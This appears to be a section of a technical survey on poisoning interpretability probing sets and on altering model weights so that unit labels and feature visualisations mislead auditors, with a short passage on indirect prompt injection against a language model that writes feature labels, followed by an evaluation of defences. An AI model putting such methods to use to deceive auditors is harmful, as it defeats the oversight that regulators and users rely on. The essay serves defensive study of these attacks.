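Srivastava and colleagues write that an attacker could "easily" poison a probing set when people exchange it over a network. This seems too strong, because computing the changes takes time. An interceptor who wants to avoid a suspicious delay would need to prepare the changes in advance, which is possible if the probing set and the model are both public. They can then substitute the whole file. If the set is private, they have to capture it and compute the changes before sending it on.

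Ordinary security measures also make tampering harder. An encrypted connection prevents anyone who doesn't control one end of the connection from altering the file in transit. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, reveals any change if the recipient gets the correct code by another route. People don't always use these measures, as the audit of steering libraries found.

An insider can avoid both obstacles by altering the images before anyone encrypts them or computes a checksum. The insider could work for the auditor, the developer or the organisation that hosts the dataset, and someone at the auditor or developer may also have the model.

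An insider at the auditor who can edit the images may well be able to edit the results too. Changing "bus" to "bed" in a spreadsheet is easier than poisoning images because it doesn't require computing gradients. Poisoning the images is worth the extra effort if a colleague is likely to repeat the analysis. Repeating it would correct the false spreadsheet entry, but the poisoned images would produce the same false label again.

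### Altering the model instead

A developer who controls the model could alter it and leave the images alone. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* considers a developer who must show a biased model to a regulator. The regulator looks at the images that activate each unit most and may notice that a unit favours one group of people. Before handing the model over, the developer therefore retrains it slightly to solve

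$$\min_{\theta} \; \alpha L_A(\theta) + (1 - \alpha) L_M(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. $L_A$ is small when the units give the explanation the developer wants, and $L_M$ is small when the model's predictions stay as they were. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. To hide a bias, the developer uses pictures labelled by gender or race, which the regulator is assumed not to have. $L_A$ then measures the difference between the two groups in the mean and mean square of each unit's activation. Reducing $L_A$ makes the units look fairer, while keeping $L_M$ small preserves the unfair predictions.

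Changing the weights can be cheap. Even an attack on a whole layer of AlexNet lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, attack a different kind of explanation, feature visualisation. This method usually starts from random noise and changes it step by step to increase a unit's activation, until a picture emerges. The intermediate images look nothing like photographs, so the developer can change how the unit responds to them without much affecting its response to real pictures. The attack changes the unit's activations on images between the noise and a picture the developer chooses, so that each step leads towards that picture.

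The case study is a weapon detector trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. In the original model, the visualisation of the relevant feature showed a rifle, which would have alerted an auditor. After the attack, the visualisation resembled a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless and recognised 98% of other weapons, down from 99.3%. The feature still separated pictures of rifles perfectly from other pictures.

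Bareeva and colleagues suggest that auditors also look at the real images that activate the feature most. This check would have exposed the deception for the rifle feature, because none of its top 100 images, before or after the attack, showed that kind of penguin. The two lists had about 91 images in common, a Jaccard similarity (shared images as a fraction of all the images in either list) of 0.84.

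It would not expose every attack on the weights. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, present an attack that changes the generated picture and the top real images together. The attack gave most units in a layer the same top images, which made the images useless as explanations but might also make an auditor suspicious. Some circuits, which are groups of connected units that together compute a feature, survived this attack, but another attack designed for circuits changed those too.

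#### When poisoning the data is easier

These results weaken the case for worrying about images supplied by the developer. A developer who can freely change the weights has several ways to deceive an auditor, and some of them work even if the auditor supplies the images.

But the developer can't always change the model undetected. A regulator may already hold a copy of the weights, or customers may be running an approved version. The model may come from another company, or its weights may be public. In all these cases, comparing files would reveal any change to the model. Poisoning the probing set leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer who discovers the embarrassing unit only after submitting the model can still alter the images.

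Retraining can also reduce the model's accuracy, which poisoning the probing set does not. When Bareeva and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 to produce a convincing false picture, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. In a separate test with 16 networks of different sizes, the widest lost 2 to 5 percentage points and the narrowest lost 30 to 51. Even a small loss may force a developer to repeat expensive tests, for instance on a medical device.

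The other three attackers often can't change the model, so the comparison doesn't apply to them. A developer could also combine the two methods. The check that Bareeva and colleagues propose relies on real images, and a developer who supplies those images could alter them to match the false visualisation. None of these papers tests the combination.

### How practical the attack is

The papers on probing-set poisoning argue from imagined scenarios, not from incidents. The closest real cases involve training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe three.

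- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay corrupted it through their conversations in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it offline.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
- Someone submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that shares information about malicious software, so that it would misclassify that family.

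All three systems kept learning from material that anyone could submit. Most probing sets are fixed collections, so an attacker usually can't alter them this way. The VirusTotal case is the closest parallel, because the attacker contributed to a shared resource that many others relied on, as a contributor to a concept set does.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. Probing-set poisoning doesn't require that control, and it takes little computing power. Brown and Kvinge took only 20 gradient steps per image and used two graphics processors, one through a commercial cloud notebook. An attacker with the model can also test the result as often as they like before anyone else sees it, which the people attacking Gmail presumably could not do.

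An attacker could also alter a probing set through a large public dataset. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a data repository may hold only labels and links, with the images on other people's servers. Whoever controls one of those servers can replace an image after the dataset's creators have checked it. Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the links, and an analyst draws a probing set of 36,500 images at random, the size used in one of the MILAN experiments. About 36 of them would come from the attacker, more than twice MILAN's 15 exemplars. To become exemplars, these images would still have to activate the unit more strongly than any others, but the attacker could use any images instead of being limited to tiny changes.

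A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. People noticed that Tay had been corrupted because the chatbot's behaviour changed in public. Poisoning a probing set doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the only sign is a wrong word in a table of explanations that few people read.

An attacker's potential gain is also limited at present. A false label is valuable only if someone would have acted on the true one. The auditors in the skin-colour example and the weapon-detector study are both hypothetical, and neither paper names a regulator that approves or rejects models based on unit labels. Attackers would have a much stronger motive if regulators began to do so.

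### Standards and law

The definitions of poisoning and evasion in the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues don't fit this attack, and the taxonomy has no separate category for it. Neither its index nor its glossary lists an attack on explanations. Of the six capabilities it lists for attackers of predictive models, the closest to altering a probing set is control of testing data, which it connects with attempts to change a model's predictions.

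The taxonomy does cover one variant, which it calls indirect prompt injection. Where a language model writes the feature labels, an attacker could tell it what to write by hiding an instruction in one of the passages it reads. The taxonomy lists incorrect summaries among the possible effects. The passage would still have to activate the feature strongly enough to be selected.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. Its cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, which appear on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, call for measures against attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components used in training, and against inputs designed to make the model err. They also mention confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but not data used to explain a model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an analysis of these rules, similarly traces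 unwanted changes in a model's output to the model, its input data or its training data.

The list in Article 15 is open-ended, because it sets out what the measures must "include, where appropriate". The broader duty is to resist attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". If a product shows its user an explanation with each decision, a court might well count that explanation as an output. The case is weaker for an auditor's separate labelling tool, because poisoning its images does not change what the audited system does.

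These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

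Even then, the broader duty in Article 15 will cover only attempts by "unauthorised third parties". That includes an interceptor and perhaps a malicious contributor, but not a developer who poisons the images for their own audit. Rules against misleading an auditor might apply to that developer.

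## Which defences have been tested

Only a few experiments have tested defences against a poisoned probing set, and the people who designed the attacks ran most of these experiments. Srivastava and colleagues tried three defences for unit labels, and Brown and Kvinge tried one for concept vectors. None of the four was reliable. Combining layers and using robust averages gave partial protection to concept vectors and steering vectors. Nobody appears to have tested the other proposals against this attack, although some of them look stronger.

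### Checking the model's accuracy

MILAN usually takes its probing images from the model's validation set, where every image is labelled, so an analyst could measure the model's accuracy on them before running MILAN and treat a drop as a warning. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the "bus" unit. They altered more and more images to change its description to "beds", and accuracy on the whole set fell by less than 2 percentage points.

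The small number of altered images nearly guarantees that result. Altering 800 of 36,500 images can't lower accuracy by more than 2.2 points, even if the network misclassifies every one. Any attack that alters few images will pass a check of overall accuracy.

Checking accuracy for each class separately should be more sensitive than checking overall accuracy. The set covers 365 classes, with about 100 pictures of each. If an attacker altered half the bedroom pictures and the network misclassified half of those, accuracy on bedrooms could fall by 25 points while overall accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. But an attacker who expects this check can add a term to the objective that keeps the predictions the same, as many attacks on explanations of single images already do.

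### Hiding the masks and the score

A company that labels units for others could keep its similarity score and its concept masks private. Hiding the score doesn't help, because the attack never uses it, but an attacker without the concept masks has to use activation masks instead. The table gives the share of unit labels in VGG16 that the untargeted attack changed.

| Layer and masks | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
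|---|---|---|---|
| 10th, annotated masks | 57% | 96% | 100% |
| 10th, activation masks | 5% | 8% | 14% |
| 13th (last), annotated masks | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| 13th (last), activation masks | 5% | 23% | 46% |

The 46% is the supplement's figure, which the main text overstates.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that secrecy is not a viable defence, but it did better in their tests than this suggests. At 2/255, it cut the rate in the last layer from 71% to 5%, more than any other defence they tried. The better reason to distrust it is that an attacker can make masks with a public segmentation model, without seeing the company's.

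### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against altered inputs. The developer trains the model to give the right answer on inputs altered to fool it, which makes its predictions less sensitive to small pixel changes. Srivastava and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained this way with a budget of 2/255 and reported results for its third stage.

| Attack budget | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained |
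|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75% | 41% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 76% |
| 6/255 | 99% | 88% |

The training helped most at the budget it had prepared for, and even there the attack changed two labels in five.

Defences have worked much better against related attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) studied GradCAM, which draws a heatmap of the regions that a prediction depends on. Their attack used perturbations of up to 8/255 to try to turn the heatmap into a square without changing the prediction. It never succeeded against models defended with any of three ordinary forms of adversarial training. This is fairly strong evidence because they tuned the attack separately for each defended model and ran it for 500 steps. More elaborate forms of adversarial training that also trained on the explanations took about six times as long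 and mostly did no better. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) also reports that adversarial training is effective for concept bottleneck models.

It isn't clear why unit labels are so much harder to protect. One plausible reason is that a label can flip when two close scores swap places, while forcing a heatmap into a particular shape requires a large change. The networks and datasets also differed. Hahnemann and colleagues used a small network and pictures 32 pixels square.

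In the GradCAM study, adversarial training reduced accuracy from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. Only the developer can use this defence, and a dishonest developer has no reason to. It also produces a different model, whose units may respond to different things, so an auditor can't use it to find out what the original model's units do.

Retraining the explainer avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder but could guarantee very few of its top features. They also warn that stability is worthless on its own, since an autoencoder that always reported the same harmless features would be perfectly stable.

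### Looking at the concept vector

Kim and colleagues suggested checking a concept vector by turning it into a picture with DeepDream, a form of feature visualisation. Brown and Kvinge tried this on poisoned vectors for "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly". The pictures still resembled the intended concepts, although the colours looked unnatural. Brown and Kvinge concluded that the check is probably not an effective defence.

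The test was small and may understate what the method can do. The attack targeted layer mixed4d, but the pictures came from mixed3b and mixed4b, where its effect may have been weaker. Nobody measured whether people could use the odd colours to tell poisoned vectors from clean ones, which an analyst would have to do without a clean version for comparison.

People can also believe a false explanation when they examine it closely. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 participants used explanations, some of which the researchers had manipulated, to judge whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. Many participants were deceived.

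### Hashes, records and independent images

In their 2023 survey, Baniecki and Biecek conclude that existing defences don't clearly address data poisoning or attacks on concept-based explanations. Ordinary data security would still stop some of these attacks.

If the dataset's creator publishes a cryptographic hash of every image (a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge), anyone can detect a later change of even one pixel. This works for any perturbation, so it doesn't need to be tested against each attack. The hashes should also cover the examples without the concept, because Schnoor and colleagues show that concept vectors depend strongly on them too.

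A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If the supplier poisoned the file before computing the hash, the hash will still match. A provenance record, which lists who created or edited each file and when, has the same weakness if the supplier writes it. The record can still help investigators afterwards, and it may deter an insider who would have to sign the change.

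If the auditor collects the images, the developer has no opportunity to poison them. Where that is impractical, as it may be with medical scans, the auditor could obtain some of the same scans from the hospital and compare them with the developer's copies. If the developer altered 4% of the images, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one altered image, which an exact comparison would reveal. This works only if the hospital kept the originals, and it won't expose a developer who only left images out.

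### Smoothing, compression and detectors

An analyst could also try to destroy the perturbations before labelling, for example by blurring or compressing every image. There appear to be no published tests of this on probing sets, but experiments with random noise suggest that such processing might itself change the explanations. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5/255, changed 29% of MILAN's descriptions in VGG16's last layer. When Brown and Kvinge added noise to clean pictures of stripes, the "striped" score for zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.62 in one layer but barely changed in two others.

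Adding noise about as large as the perturbation may not remove its effect, because the perturbation still pushes the unit's activation in one direction while the effects of the noise largely cancel out. Blurring and compression might work better because they discard fine detail, but an attacker who expects a blur can compute gradients through it and design changes that survive.

Another option is to detect altered images and discard them. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) presents a detector that uses small, randomly chosen sets of activations from a network's final layers. Earlier detectors model what activations normally look like and flag any image whose activations seem too unlikely.

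Even an imperfect detector could be useful. If one caught 90% of the 2,532 altered images in the bus example and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would flag about 2,890 images, nearly four in five of them poisoned. The analyst could discard them all and lose only about 600 clean images. These rates are illustrative, because researchers built these detectors for attacks that change a model's prediction. An attack on a single unit in the middle of the network may leave fewer traces in the final layers.

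Token pushing could be especially hard for a detector that looks for unlikely activations, because it moves images towards the average of real images, which is the most likely point under a simple bell-shaped model. It might be better to check whether images lie unusually close together, as the altered ones do. An attacker could avoid this by matching each altered image to a different real image.

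Many defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) retested two defences for explanations of graph networks, which work on data made of nodes and links, and found both ineffective against stronger attacks (*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*). A test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

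### Cross-checking a label

If two probing sets come from independent sources, an attacker may be able to poison only one. Different labels for the same unit are weak evidence of poisoning, since Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels for about half of the units they compared across two unpoisoned datasets. Matching labels are more informative, because a poisoned set is unlikely to produce the same label as a clean one. Comparing the sets could therefore identify many units whose labels were probably not altered, but it would not show whether the other labels were.

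Applying several explanation methods to the same images is a less promising defence. Baniecki and Biecek report that averaging several kinds of heatmap can protect an explanation when the attack targets only one of them. The attacks on probing sets are less specific to one method. Brown and Kvinge's altered images misled both TCAV and a form of feature visualisation, and the attack on unit labels works even when the attacker doesn't know the similarity score.

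Checking a label should take far fewer images than finding one. If the developer's images give a unit the label "bed", the auditor can photograph 20 beds and see whether the unit responds. An attacker could prepare for this by choosing a false label that names an object the unit responds to weakly. The auditor would then need to compare that response with the unit's responses to other objects.

Bareeva and colleagues found that looking further down the list of images that activate a unit often recovers the original concept after an attack on the model's weights. This may also work for a poisoned probing set, because if the attacker has replaced only the 15 exemplars, the next 100 images may still show buses. The attacker would need more altered images to replace those too, but the attack on MILAN already used 800.

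#### Changing a unit and watching the output

A causal test measures how a unit affects the model's outputs instead of what activates it. The analyst sets the unit's activation to zero and sees which outputs change. If zeroing the supposed "bed" unit makes the model worse at recognising bus stations but not bedrooms, the label is probably wrong.

A causal test, which sets the unit to zero and measures the effect, could seem to confirm the false label if it is run on the poisoned set. The attack lowers the unit's activation on the bus pictures, so setting the unit to zero has little effect there. The attack also raises the activation on bed pictures, where removing the unit may now have a larger effect. The test would be much more convincing on clean pictures, although a unit may show no effect at all if other units can replace it.

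Ordinary feature visualisation doesn't use a probing set, so poisoning one can't affect it, although a developer could alter the model's weights as well. No one appears to have tested either cross-check on a poisoned probing set.

### Voting over parts of the data

Voting is the only certified defence here, meaning that it comes with a proof covering every possible attack up to a certain size. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed it for poisoned training data in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

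1. Divide the training set into $k$ parts that don't overlap, using a fixed rule that considers each example by itself.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Let the classifiers vote on each new input.

Adding or removing one example affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, each corrupted vote can shrink the lead by at most 2. Leaving ties aside, the answer is safe from up to

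$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. Altering an example counts as two, since it removes the old version and adds a new one, which the rule may assign to a different part.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the model's answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions to or removals from the training set. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the guarantee covered nine such changes. That is about four altered images in a training set of 50,000, because altering an image counts as one removal and one addition.

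#### Applying it to unit labels

The same idea would work for labels. The analyst would divide the probing set, label the unit separately with each part and take the most common label. If the analyst divides the images by their original order rather than their pixels, altering an image affects only one vote instead of two. Each part would also need its own activation threshold, so that altered images couldn't shift the threshold for other parts.

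The difficulty is the number of parts. The table shows the best case for Broden's 63,296 images, where every part gives the same label before the attack.

| Parts | Images in each part | Pictures of an average object in each part | Altered images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 3,014 | 23 | 10 |
| 101 | 627 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,001 | 63 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 5,065 | 12 | 0.1 | 2,532 |
| 12,661 | 5 | 0.04 | 6,330 |

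The attack on the "bus" unit altered 2,532 images. To guarantee the label against that many altered images, the analyst would have to split the probing set into parts of 12 images, and most parts wouldn't contain a bus. Srivastava and colleagues altered up to 10% of Broden, or about 6,330 images. That is enough to alter an image in every part if there are 6,330 parts or fewer, and the guarantee fails once the attacker can do so in just over half of them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that voting defences assume the poisoned examples are few compared with the whole set.

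The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one altered image can flip a part's vote, but voting probably wouldn't help much in practice either. If the attacker spreads the altered images evenly, each of 101 parts would contain about 25 of them among 627 images. This is the same 4% as in the full set, so most parts may well give the same false label. The bootstrap fails for the same reason.

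Voting looks more useful for methods that depend on a few exemplars. In an undivided set, an attacker can replace all 15 of MILAN's exemplars with 15 well-chosen images. If the set were split into 101 parts, the attacker would have to do this in 51 of them, which would take 765 images. But each part would contain only about 360 images, so its exemplars would show the unit's preferred concept less clearly.

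Later work has tried to get more from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) combines small parts of the data into larger, overlapping ones. Bagging draws random subsets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that bagging's guarantees hold only with a certain probability. Neither approach adds examples of rare concepts.

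Li and colleagues used votes to protect explanations, which is closer to the present problem. They wanted to identify the links in a graph that matter most to a prediction, but dividing the graph into separate parts left each part too sparse to explain. They therefore added links to each part from the complete graph, in which every node connects to every other. The attacker can't change the complete graph, so altering one link still affects only one part. On one artificial dataset, the method guaranteed that at least two of the five important links would remain in the explanation when an attacker altered 6.2 links on average.

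An auditor with a small collection of trusted images could borrow this idea and add them to every part, so that each part contains some genuine images of common concepts. This is untested, and it would need enough trusted images to influence the label.

The analyst could also divide the images by contributor, so that each person could affect only one concept vector, however many pictures they altered. With 40 striped pictures from ten photographers, a malicious photographer could corrupt one of the ten vectors. Someone could get around this defence by contributing under several names.

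### Matching defences to attackers

The best defence depends on when the attacker can reach the images.

| Attacker | Most suitable defence | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer under audit | Images that the auditor collects, or checks against originals from another source | Alter the model |
| Contributor to a shared set | Voting by contributor, and comparison with an independent set | Contribute under several names |
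| Someone who intercepts the data | Hashes or signatures that arrive by another route | Very little, unless they control that route too |
| Insider | Signed records, and a colleague who repeats the work from a separately stored copy | Alter the images before anyone makes the copy |

Interception is the easiest of the four to prevent, and preventing it requires no knowledge of machine learning. The developer is the hardest to stop, because hashes can't reveal changes made by whoever supplies the original images, and adversarial training depends on the developer's cooperation. An auditor who has to accept the developer's images should at least test the most important labels on a few images from another source.

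The table omits detectors and smoothing because their success depends more on what the attacker expects than on who the attacker is. They may work against someone who reuses a published attack unchanged. The developer can run any public detector before submitting the images and adjust them until they pass, but a contributor usually can't know which detector each later analyst will use.
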